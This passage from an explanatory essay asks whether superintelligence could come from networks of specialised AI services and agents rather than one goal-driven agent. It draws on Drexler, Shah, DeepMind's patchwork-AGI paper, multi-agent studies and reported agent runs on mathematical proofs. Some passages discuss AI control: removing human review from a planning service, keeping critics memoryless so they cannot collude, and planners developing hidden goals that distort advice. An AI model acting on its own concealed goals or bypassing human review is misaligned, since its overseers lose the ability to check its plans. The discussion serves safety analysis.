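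### Simon's two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, was interested in why complex things so often consist of separable parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. Whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker has to put down the unfinished work, and it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so when he is interrupted he loses all his work on it. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch therefore takes 111 small assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), and when Hora is interrupted, he loses only the one in progress.

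Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a piece. The expected number of additions, including wasted ones, before someone completes *n* in a row is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.01

For Tempus, *n* is 1,000 and the answer is about 2.3 million. For Hora, *n* is 10 and the answer is about 10.6 for each of the 111 assemblies, or 1,174 in total. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora.

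Simon put the figure at about 4,000 because he used a rougher count. He calculated that Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts to complete an assembly and wastes 20 times as much work on each attempt (100 pieces against 5), while Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete. This gives 20,000 × 20 ÷ 111, or about 3,600, which he rounded up. But Hora loses roughly five pieces only when the phone interrupts an attempt. Nine out of ten of his attempts succeed and use all ten pieces, so the average attempt uses about 9.6. Replacing 5 with 9.6 roughly halves the ratio.

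Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is 0.1% instead of 1%, then by the same formula Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora.

Simon used the story to explain evolution, which he stressed doesn't require a purpose. Pieces can come together at random, and stable combinations last long enough to become parts of larger ones. He thought problem-solving worked similarly. A burglar opening a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each would need 50 billion billion tries on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at the right setting. Gwern's daydreaming loop, which stores promising pairs of ideas and builds on them later, needs a signal like the click to identify those pairs.

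### When the parts can't be separated

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within hours in each room but takes days to even out across the building. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only through their average temperatures in the long run, so one thermometer per room is then enough to follow the whole building.

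A drug search is nearly decomposable where one team can use another's result without knowing how it was obtained. Trial designers need to know the safe dose of a compound, but not every experiment that established it. The chemistry may be harder to divide. Suppose one system alters a molecule so that it binds more tightly to the enzyme, but each change makes it harder for the body to absorb. A second system then restores the absorption and weakens the binding. The two could undo each other's work indefinitely, even if there is a molecule that binds tightly and is absorbed well.

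This is like the safe without clicks, because neither system can tell whether its part is right until the other part is right too. A single system could handle both properties, or the two systems could exchange so much more information that they almost become one. This part of the problem therefore favours a larger store of knowledge or tighter coordination, but neither requires a lasting goal, since a system can search for a molecule with both properties and then stop.

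Simon thought that systems in which every part affects every other part about equally were rare in nature. If so, much of science should suit a division of labour. But his examples were mostly things that already exist, such as molecules, organisms and companies. Problems that can't be split into separate parts may be more common among those still unsolved, because people have had more success with divisible ones.

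### What the mechanisms have in common

All these mechanisms need an interface, a form that lets one part use another's results. They also need a selection rule that determines which contributions survive or spread.

| Mechanism | Interface | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | One number for each good | What buyers will pay |
| Markets in beliefs | A probability for each statement | Profit once the answer is known |
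| Shared workspaces | Partial conclusions in a common format | The scheduler's ranking, or competition to broadcast |
| Near-decomposable structure | Finished units or averages | Whether a part holds together or passes a test |

An interface doesn't favour any outcome, so it isn't a will. Systems could use the same blackboard format to share hypotheses about a medicine or a poison.

A selection rule can rank contributions without ranking states of the world, so favouring some things over others does not make it a will. For example, Hanson's rule rewards a trader for moving the probability of a successful trial towards the truth, whether the trial succeeds or fails. It works just as well when one trader hopes for a cure and another has bet heavily on the drug company's collapse.

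The people who set up the market may well have a goal, and they can pursue it by choosing which questions to ask and how much money to attach to each. A company that subsidised only questions about kidney disease would learn mostly about kidney disease. It could stop paying after the trial. A dozen organisations that otherwise disagree could also each fund their own questions in the same market.

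## Superintelligence as a network of services or agents

Prices, betting markets and blackboards combine knowledge about questions that somebody has already asked. In a 2019 report, Drexler goes further and proposes that an entire superintelligence could consist of systems with separate jobs, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Each service, such as a translation program, completes a given task with limited time and resources. Developers would keep adding services until the collection could do almost anything people want done, better than any person could.

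In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" means the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do every task people routinely do. He avoided "AGI" because people take it to mean an agent.

### Learning, building and doing

Drexler argues that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, the expert could still solve hard problems. Learning and competence are closely linked in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. Training produces software that can then stay fixed, however many people use it.

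Self-driving cars show why improving systems centrally can be an advantage. A company does better by pooling the records of its whole fleet, which may cover millions of miles a day, than by letting each car learn from its own journeys. It trains an improved version of the driving software and sends it to every car, so the fleet gets better without any car changing itself.

Drexler separates development from application for similar reasons. A translation program doesn't need to contain the tools used to build it. The development system can use far more data and computing power than the finished product, and testers can examine a product that won't change after they approve it.

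In a summary of Drexler's report, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the dangerous systems are those that learn or plan while in use. A program whose training has ended can still write notes to an external memory, read them later and build plans from them. This is a serious gap in Drexler's argument, since many AI agents now keep such notes. Developers can separate learning from competence, but this isn't technically necessary.

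### Finding a service, or building one

Someone will always ask for something that no existing service can do. Drexler answers that developing a new service is itself a service. One system interprets the request and asks for clarification, others suggest designs, train a candidate and test it, and others monitor the product and upgrade it. Each of these jobs is finite. Development services also build and improve one another, a regress he calls "loopy, not infinite".

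A large collection also needs a way to match requests to services. Drexler suggests a map of tasks, on which similar tasks are close together. Each position is a list of numbers, and real systems use tens to thousands of numbers for each item. Suppose there are only two:

| Item | Position |
|---|---|
| Request: predict whether a compound harms the liver | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Service that predicts organ damage | (0.6, 0.8) |
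| Translation service | (0.6, −0.8) |

A common measure of closeness multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. For the organ-damage service this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the translation service it gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the request goes to the organ-damage service.

Drexler pictures each service as a tile covering part of a map of tasks, with larger tiles for broader services. If no tile covers a request, it goes to a slower layer of systems that can train a new service, and if they fail, to broader systems for AI research. Finding the right service for a request is practical even at a large scale. He cites a 2017 method that finds the 100 nearest items among more than ten million within milliseconds. The retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products.

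The map sends a task to a suitable system, but it doesn't combine facts. A request for a Raynaud's syndrome treatment would go to a service that finds treatments, which would still have to discover that fish oil was relevant.

Drexler's evidence also shows that specialisation doesn't require separate programs. He describes a 2017 translation model with thousands of small networks and a manager component that sends each piece of a sentence to a few of them. During training, these networks specialised in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles, though a user would still call the model one system.

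### Agents as products

Drexler's model includes agents, but their tasks are limited and they are products of AI development. In his talk, Drexler counted self-driving cars among these agents and said people will want many other services of this kind.

Drexler argues that AI development does not need a self-modifying agent with general abilities. Designing a chip, inventing a training method and writing a benchmark are different jobs, and none requires competence at everything. Putting them all inside one agent would hide the work without making it simpler.

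### The drug search as a set of services

In reply to Soares's cancer example, Drexler divides biomedical research into scientific work, research management, clinical practice and public oversight, with different people responsible for each. A search for the kidney drug might go like this:

1. A company's managers decide to look for a treatment and set a budget.
2. A conversational service asks what they want. For instance, would slowing the disease be enough, and which side effects would be acceptable? It turns their answers into a specification.
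3. An orchestrator sends narrower requests to the chemistry, genetics and hospital-records services, and passes results between them until the shelved compound stands out.
4. Several services propose trials, and others look for faults in the proposals.
5. The managers choose a trial, regulators approve or reject it, and patients decide whether to take part.
6. Developers use the results to improve the services.

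People set the goals in steps 1, 2 and 5. Drexler expects AI to help them do this, for example by describing how each proposal is likely to affect people or predicting which parts of a plan they would object to. He regards human oversight as part of the task, and the law requires much of it anyway.

The systems also don't need a single score for ranking the trials in step 5. Suppose trial A takes two years and costs £60 million, trial B takes four years and costs £30 million, and trial C takes four years and costs £50 million. A service can discard C, because B takes the same time and costs less. Choosing between A and B depends on whether saving two years is worth an extra £30 million to the managers, so the service presents both. This rule, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is to discard an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

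Managers can only choose from the trials they are shown, so whatever writes the list has considerable power. Drexler would have rival services write the proposals, which helps if the services don't all overlook the same thing.

Most of the integration happens in step 3, which the model covers in little detail beyond treating coordination as another service. The orchestrator must retain the goal of finding a kidney treatment for as long as the search lasts, perhaps for years, but this is still a task goal. If the company has the lasting purpose of curing kidney disease in general, its managers can keep responsibility for that.

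### Whether people would build the single agent anyway

Shah expected services to come first and a single agent to overtake them later. In the summary of Drexler's report, Shah based this on the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system to go from raw input to final output. In computer vision and language processing, such systems had beaten designs made of separate stages. If the same holds for research as a whole, one system trained on the entire drug search would eventually outperform the collection of services in the six steps above.

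Drexler accepted end-to-end training as a way to build a service, but he asked what reward would train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling a tennis-playing robot, and why anyone would call that one task. His question has been partly answered by language models, which learn both chemistry and Greek from the single objective of predicting text, although that objective alone doesn't teach a system to run a laboratory for five years.

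The AI safety writer Wei Dai asked why nobody would assemble an agent from services. Someone could take a service that writes strategic plans, remove the step that prepares them for human review, and send the plans straight to machines. In comments on the summary of Drexler's report, Shah suggested that Drexler would see little advantage in such an agent, because everyone else would have equally capable services. Shah also thought that an agent with very long-term goals might require a conceptual breakthrough, since existing methods trained systems to optimise over limited periods. But Shah couldn't fully explain this intuition, and agreed with Dai that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

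Dai's question assumes that services could reach superintelligence without a will, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence needs one. But if adding a lasting goal is as easy as Dai suggests, somebody will probably do it soon afterwards.

Another of Scott Alexander's doubts in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* was about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People do these tasks with common sense, which they get from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler agrees that a system for such tasks would need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as it went, but he would still call it a service.

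Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to create than services. If developers trained AIs in simulated worlds, much as evolution shaped people in the real one, the AIs might acquire drives along with general knowledge. So far, language models have acquired most of their general knowledge from text, which makes this worry less pressing than it was in 2019. Third, Alexander expected that people would eventually build agents because agents would be more effective. This resembles Gwern's argument that choosing what to look at makes a system more capable.

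There is also a commercial reason to build an open-ended agent. Drexler argues that people want particular services and have little use for such an agent, but one reader replied that an agent that earns money with little or no supervision could be very useful to anyone who wants more of it. This seems right, even if the agent were no better at science than a set of services.

### What language models changed

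One language model can now do many of the jobs that Drexler expected to need separate systems. In 2023 he replied that people still specialise these models for particular work, through further training or a prompt that describes the role. A company can give one model several roles, and each can work without information about what the others are doing.

This reply preserves the most relevant part of Drexler's model. He was wrong to expect knowledge to be divided among many systems, but a single store of knowledge has not required a single set of goals, and a system can now take on a specialist role temporarily.

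In 2019 he argued that fitting every ability into one agent would be more complicated than building services. In 2023 he conceded that language models significantly weakened this argument, though not decisively. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them even though services reduced their value. He also pointed out that a language model without goals of its own can play a character that has them. It may carry out a small job or propose a plan for world conquest, depending on the prompt.

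Drexler's alternative to a single powerful agent is what he calls an open agency. It gives task-focused systems fairly stable roles, such as proposing plans or criticising them, and lets people inspect how they work together. The critics keep no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it hard for them to develop a habit of approving bad plans in return for favours. Drexler knew of no persuasive argument that a single agent would be safer or more valuable.

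Developers could fill all these roles with copies of one model, but the copies might miss the same mistakes. Drexler suggests making the copies different through training and prompts. A prompt can make a model more critical, but it can't supply a fact about liver damage that the model never learned.

### Taking an agent apart

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas look at the same possibility from the other direction, by asking which parts make up an agent. They list four:

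- *Goals*: what the agent is trying to achieve, such as a treatment for kidney disease.
- *Implementation capacity*: the ability to act, for instance through laboratory equipment, money or staff.
- *Situational awareness*: knowledge of the circumstances, such as which experiments have failed and how much money is left.
- *Planning capacity*: the ability to choose actions that serve the goals in those circumstances.

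A person usually has all four in one body, but they can also be split across separate systems. Scaffolding, which includes software connections, data formats and written instructions, carries information between these systems.

One way to divide the work is to give only the planning to a separate adviser. A laboratory director, for example, describes the situation and the goal to the adviser, receives a plan and carries it out. The adviser can work for a rival laboratory the next day. Human coaches work like this, and so does a chatbot when someone asks it for advice.

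At the other extreme, only the goals are separate from the rest of the system. A doctor treating a patient in a coma understands the situation, makes the plans and carries them out, but tries to follow the patient's wishes. An AI in the doctor's position would look like a complete agent to anyone watching, even though its goals came from someone else. The scaffolding has to keep the doctor, or the AI, faithful to those goals.

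All these splits have a drawback, because the parts must pass information to each other. In the kidney search, if the hospital-records system passes on "risk of liver damage" without mentioning the blood-pressure drug, the planner may abandon a good treatment. If it passes on every record, the planner has to repeat much of the analysis. Better formats and shared memory reduce this problem, but a single system with all the information about the case might avoid it.

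It is also uncertain how far planning can be separated from having goals. People can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it, so planning for someone else's goal is clearly possible. But training a very strong planner could give it goals of its own as a side effect, and these could distort its advice. Soares expects something like this to happen on long research projects. The four-part list shows which designs are possible in principle, but developers may not be able to train all of them.

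### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's services and the separated parts of an agent both suggest that someone designs the whole system. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what might happen without such a designer. They hypothesise that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself, and call this patchwork AGI.

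In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines everything into a summary.

This example shows how a network can have an ability that its members lack, but the task doesn't need a network, because one current model with a search tool and the ability to run code can do all four jobs. *Distributional AGI Safety* also says most models cannot complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. As single agents improve, fewer tasks need a network.

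The economic argument doesn't depend on any such inability. Tomašev and colleagues say the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 requests a day, and 900 of them are simple enough for specialist models. The top model costs £1 a request, a specialist model costs 5p, and deciding where to send each request costs 1p.

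| | Top model does everything | Network of specialists and top model |
|---|---|---|
| Top model costs £1 a request | £1,000 | £155 |
| Top model costs 5p a request | £50 | £60 |

At the higher price, the network saves the firm £845 a day. If the top model becomes as cheap as a specialist, the network costs more than using the top model alone, because the firm still pays for routing. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if top models become much cheaper. But that small saving may not cover the cost of routing requests and checking the results, so the argument for a network is strongest where the price gap is large.

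Communication standards can reduce the work of connecting specialised agents. Without them, a firm has to build a new connection whenever one agent needs another agent or a tool. Tomašev and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced to connect AI systems with tools and data, and to Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents exchange work. An agent that needs a skill can then find another agent that has it, and in some markets could buy that skill. The researchers think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

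With good enough standards, a patchwork might not need a central orchestrator. It could also develop suddenly, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at dividing tasks among existing agents.

### How anyone would notice

A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a patchwork may have no release date and no single owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

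- Groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects to count as general intelligence.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can complete become steadily harder.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
- Some agents form stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information and act as lasting "intelligence cores".

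A group's ability to do what no member can do shows very little by itself, since even a bakery can do things that no single baker can. The breadth of the tasks is much more informative, although someone still has to decide how much breadth is enough. Comparing a group with its members can also mislead, because if one agent improved until it could do everything the group could, the group would no longer qualify, despite being as capable as before. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the change might be gradual, in which case the trend would be more useful than any threshold.

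A patchwork might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues say that a network would still count, in a weaker sense, if it hired human experts for narrow or physical tasks but set the objectives itself. In Drexler's drug search, people set the objectives and AI systems do the narrow tasks. The two networks could use the same agents and communication standards, so to tell them apart an observer would have to find out whether people or the network set the objectives.

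The hypothesis leaves open whether those objectives would form a unified will. Some agents might form something like a company, which could be a group agent with goals of its own. Others might only trade with one another, each for its own client. Tomašev and colleagues expect both could happen.

### From many general systems to superintelligence

A patchwork AGI starts with agents that are not general on their own, whereas Genewein and colleagues start with individual systems that have reached human level. They describe four possible routes from there to superintelligence: making the systems larger, finding a new approach to AI, joining many systems into a large collective, and having AI improve AI. The routes can overlap. For example, a collective might do the research that leads to a better single model.

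The case for collectives rests partly on how many AI systems could run at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. That would be enough to run ten billion copies of a model for every copy that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

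These are extrapolations, and more capable models may use up much of the gain by needing more computing power. Extra copies also help only if the work can be divided or if different attempts are useful. If all the copies lack the same fact about a drug, for example, they cannot get it from one another, however many there are.

The collective could be centralised, like the Borg-style copies Genewein and colleagues imagine, or more like a market. Context would be much easier to pass between copies. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one model may be less likely to work against one another, and that a single coordinator could deal with them all directly, without the layers of management a human organisation needs.

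Systems in a market would be more diverse and might know more between them, but they would have to put more effort into finding partners and checking results. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an open problem which form would arise in which circumstances, and how far the rules people set for these systems could influence the outcome.

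## What today's AI systems show about one agent and many

Nobody has built a superintelligent collective of either kind, but developers already divide work inside single models and among as many as 10,000 agents. Their results give some idea of when dividing the work helps, what its drawbacks are, and how much the parts have to share.

### Experts inside one network

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, like the 2017 translation model that Drexler described. Some of their layers contain many small networks, the "experts", and a router that scores every expert for each token, using numbers learned in training. The layer runs the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

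Suppose a layer has four experts, which score 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the token "liver", and the layer uses the two with the highest scores. A score of *s* gets a weight proportional to eˢ, so these two experts have weights of 73% and 27%. If the first outputs 10 and the second outputs 4, the layer passes on about 8.4. The next layer has its own router and experts, so the token may take a different path there.

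This design reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token. As a result, it uses only about 13 billion of its roughly 47 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for any one token.

The networks called "experts" in Mistral's Mixtral model did not seem to specialise by subject. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang and colleagues counted which experts the router chose for different kinds of text. The choices were very similar for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers, and differed slightly only for a set of mathematics problems. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text than to its subject. For instance, it consistently sent the spaces that indent code to the same experts. Mixtral was one early model with a few big experts,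 and models with hundreds of smaller ones may divide their work differently.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites routing as a sign that even apparently general models do best by specialising internally. That may be true, but the experts specialise in things like indentation rather than subjects like kidney disease. They also can't work separately. Training adjusts all of them together to reduce a single error, and an expert taken out of the network would produce meaningless numbers. The parts of a mixture of experts therefore make up one store of knowledge.

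### Several voices in one answer

Evans and colleagues have a different reason for thinking that one model can be a collection. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought before they answer, and these often read like an argument between people. The model proposes a solution, objects to it, and later reconciles the two. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to write more of this conversational text, which suggests that the arguing helps them answer correctly.

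It also supports the reply in the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book that one fast system could vary its approach from moment to moment. A single model can apparently get some of the benefits of a varied group this way. But the voices all draw on the same weights, so they are no more able than copies of one model to supply a fact that the model never learned. They also share the goal of answering the user's question, so their debate is not evidence that a system can work without a common goal.

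### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming for general intelligence and aim instead for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to outperform people at anything people do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They expect the best systems to be specialists, with one predicting protein structures, for example, and another folding laundry.

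Their argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program sees the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next one. Of all the sequences that begin this way, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so every prediction rule is right half the time. A rule can do better only if some sequences are more common than others.

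Chemistry, genetics and law all use language, logic and arithmetic, so learning one can help with another. The theorem rules out a method that is best at every possible task, but it doesn't show that a model trained on every human subject will be worse at chemistry than one trained only on chemistry. That depends on whether the subjects help one another or compete for space in the network, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that both happen.

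Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed and trained specifically to predict protein structures. It was far more accurate than earlier methods. They report no experiments of their own. They allow that a general system might match a protein specialist if it contained specialised parts, which is close to conceding that one system could do everything.

General models have sometimes beaten specialists. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra medical training. With carefully designed prompts, GPT-4 answered 90.2% of one set of medical exam questions correctly, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. The two had different base models, so GPT-4 may have scored higher because its base model was better. But buyers also have to choose between models with different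 bases, since a specialist that took a year to build may have to compete with a newer general model.

Efficiency is a stronger argument for specialists. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small models, each superhuman in one field. If asked to evaluate a new drug, for example, a small general model would send parts of the question to a biochemistry model and a legal model. Only the relevant models would run, which would save energy, and developers could replace one model without retraining the rest.

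Belova and colleagues concede that training a small model on good textbooks often makes it fluent in a subject without teaching it to reason deeply. They would therefore add exercises generated from knowledge graphs, which map the facts in a field and how they relate. They think general models reason deeply only in subjects such as mathematics and coding, which already have precise rules. The weak point of their proposed society is the orchestrator. In the kidney-disease search, this small model, with its shallow knowledge of medicine, would have to identify a fact about blood-pressure drugs as relevant to the trial's design.

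### Experts who don't share what they know

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) bases its case for specialists on studies of people. Kilov is answering Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who define intelligence as doing "more with less" by applying a few general ideas to many problems, and contrast this with a huge collection of calculators, each good at one thing. Kilov thinks human experts are much more like the calculators. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart patients, and expert bridge players find it harder than novices to adapt when the rules change.

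Experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in 1980 bear on how knowledge combines. They asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and attacking from all sides. When the story was presented as part of a memory test, only 3 of 15 people solved the problem. In another experiment, everyone who was told that the story was a hint solved it.

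Kilov concludes that if people count as generally intelligent despite this, so should an "archipelago" of millions of narrow AI modules with few connections between them. Kilov is arguing about what counts as general intelligence, and tests no AI systems. The tumour experiment also makes the archipelago look less promising as a route to discoveries. The participants knew the relevant idea but failed to use it, much as language models fail to combine two facts they have memorised. Even if every module were superhuman, the archipelago could still never put together the four clues about kidney disease.

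Kilov's partial answer is that human breakthroughs often come from making many half-blind guesses and keeping the few that work. Gwern's daydreaming loop would have a language model do the same. In an archipelago of specialised systems, however, the guesses would have to pass from one system to another.

### Teams of up to four agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A team had up to four agents and about the same total computing budget as an agent working alone. This matters because a team with four times the budget might win just by doing more work.

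They tried four ways of organising a team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debated one another. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some discussion between agents.

| Task | One agent's score | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
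|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent, but the results varied enormously. Financial analysis divides naturally. One agent can read news about regulation while a second studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator then combines the results. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less ground.

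The *Minecraft* tasks were mostly short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. The check was unnecessary because every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about the three-step job.

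Kim and colleagues found that extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The threshold is rough, since debate between agents slightly improved results on office work, where a single agent already scored 62.9%. If the pattern holds for better models, it is further evidence that fewer tasks will need a network of agents as single agents improve.

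Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents got tasks wrong only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Errors were therefore less of a problem than another of their figures suggests. They estimate that coordination failures multiplied the work by 17.2 in independent teams and by 4.4 in centralised ones, but this measure no longer predicted performance once they allowed for other differences between the teams.

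The experiments have several limits. The best models they used, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and the software and command-line results come from 20 tasks each. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues built from the data correctly predicted the best structure in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

### What coordination costs

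Anthropic reported a much bigger gain in 2025 for its research system, in which a lead agent sends out helpers to search the web in parallel. On the company's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On a public test of web searching, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the team's gain probably came from using more tokens.

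A team of models can still be a useful way to use more computing power on a task, because one model can hold only so much text in its context window and each helper has its own window.

Kim and colleagues found that, with equal budgets, coordination added an overhead of 58% in independent teams, 263% in decentralised teams, 285% in centralised teams and 515% in hybrid teams. If every agent has to talk to every other, the number of pairs rises from 28 in a team of 8 to 499,500 in a team of 1,000. A shared database avoids most of these connections, because each agent needs to connect only to the database.

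*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this overhead in teams of agents that build web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book about why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. The team's total kept rising, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall. Beyond about eight agents, the work of keeping up with the others outweighed the benefit to each agent of having a smaller share of the task.

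Better organisation can move this limit. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, asked an old and a new version of its agent team to rebuild the database program SQLite using only its documentation. Both versions had the same models and the same amount of time. With the model Grok 4.5, the new team passed 80% of a hidden set of tests within four hours. The old team got so out of control that Cursor had to pause it before the second hour.

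Cursor also tried using a top model to plan and a cheaper one to do the work. The quality was similar to that of a team that used one model for everything. This supports the previous section's economic case for specialised systems, at least when a strong planner has already split the job into simple pieces.

### Amdahl's law

Even with free communication, the parts of a job that have to happen in sequence limit what a team can gain. Amdahl's law, which earlier showed how human approvals would slow down a drug search, gives the limit exactly. If *n* agents can divide a share *p* of the job equally between them, then

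speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*)

| Share of the job that agents can divide | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 99 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 909 times |

If agents can split 90% of a job among themselves, the other tenth takes as long with 10,000 agents as with one, so going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 makes the job less than 1% faster. If they can split 99.9% of it, the same increase nearly doubles the speed.

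Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work, but research can also involve many agents trying different ideas when only one has to succeed. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so their attempts are unlikely to be fully independent.

### Navier–Stokes

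OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, the agents worked for 88 hours, then spent another 17 on formal verification, in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

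Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours use 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of agent time. One agent could have done the same job in much less than a century if part of the work couldn't be divided. If the agents could divide 99.9% of the job, Amdahl's law implies that one agent would have taken about nine years. If they could divide only 90%, one agent would have taken about 37 days, and nearly all the others added almost nothing.

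*OpenAI 攻克千禧难题*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone (雷峰网), describes the agents' work as a loop of constructing, correcting and verifying. Agents can work on thousands of constructions at once, but within each one a correction has to wait for the check before it. The run may therefore have been partly a division of labour and partly a lottery.

All the agents ran on one unreleased model. TIC's en la Web's *OpenAI dice haber resuelto Navier-Stokes con 10.000 agentes* (2026), citing the news agency EFE, reports that OpenAI began testing the model on the Millennium problems on 1 September, a week before announcing the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI sped up its effort after hearing of Buckmaster's work on related equations. OpenAI denies having had access to that work. Either way, people decided that this problem was worth a computing bill that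 ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts in the millions of dollars.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic has published much more about how its agents divided their work. The agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means they wrote out every step in a programming language called Lean so that a computer could check it. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles first proved it in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished in 11 days, after proving 29,500 intermediate theorems and writing 13 million lines of Lean. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, says this is more than five times the size of the main library of Lean mathematics.

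Dozens of agents shared the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, recalls that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia that kept a shared map of the proof. The work went like this:

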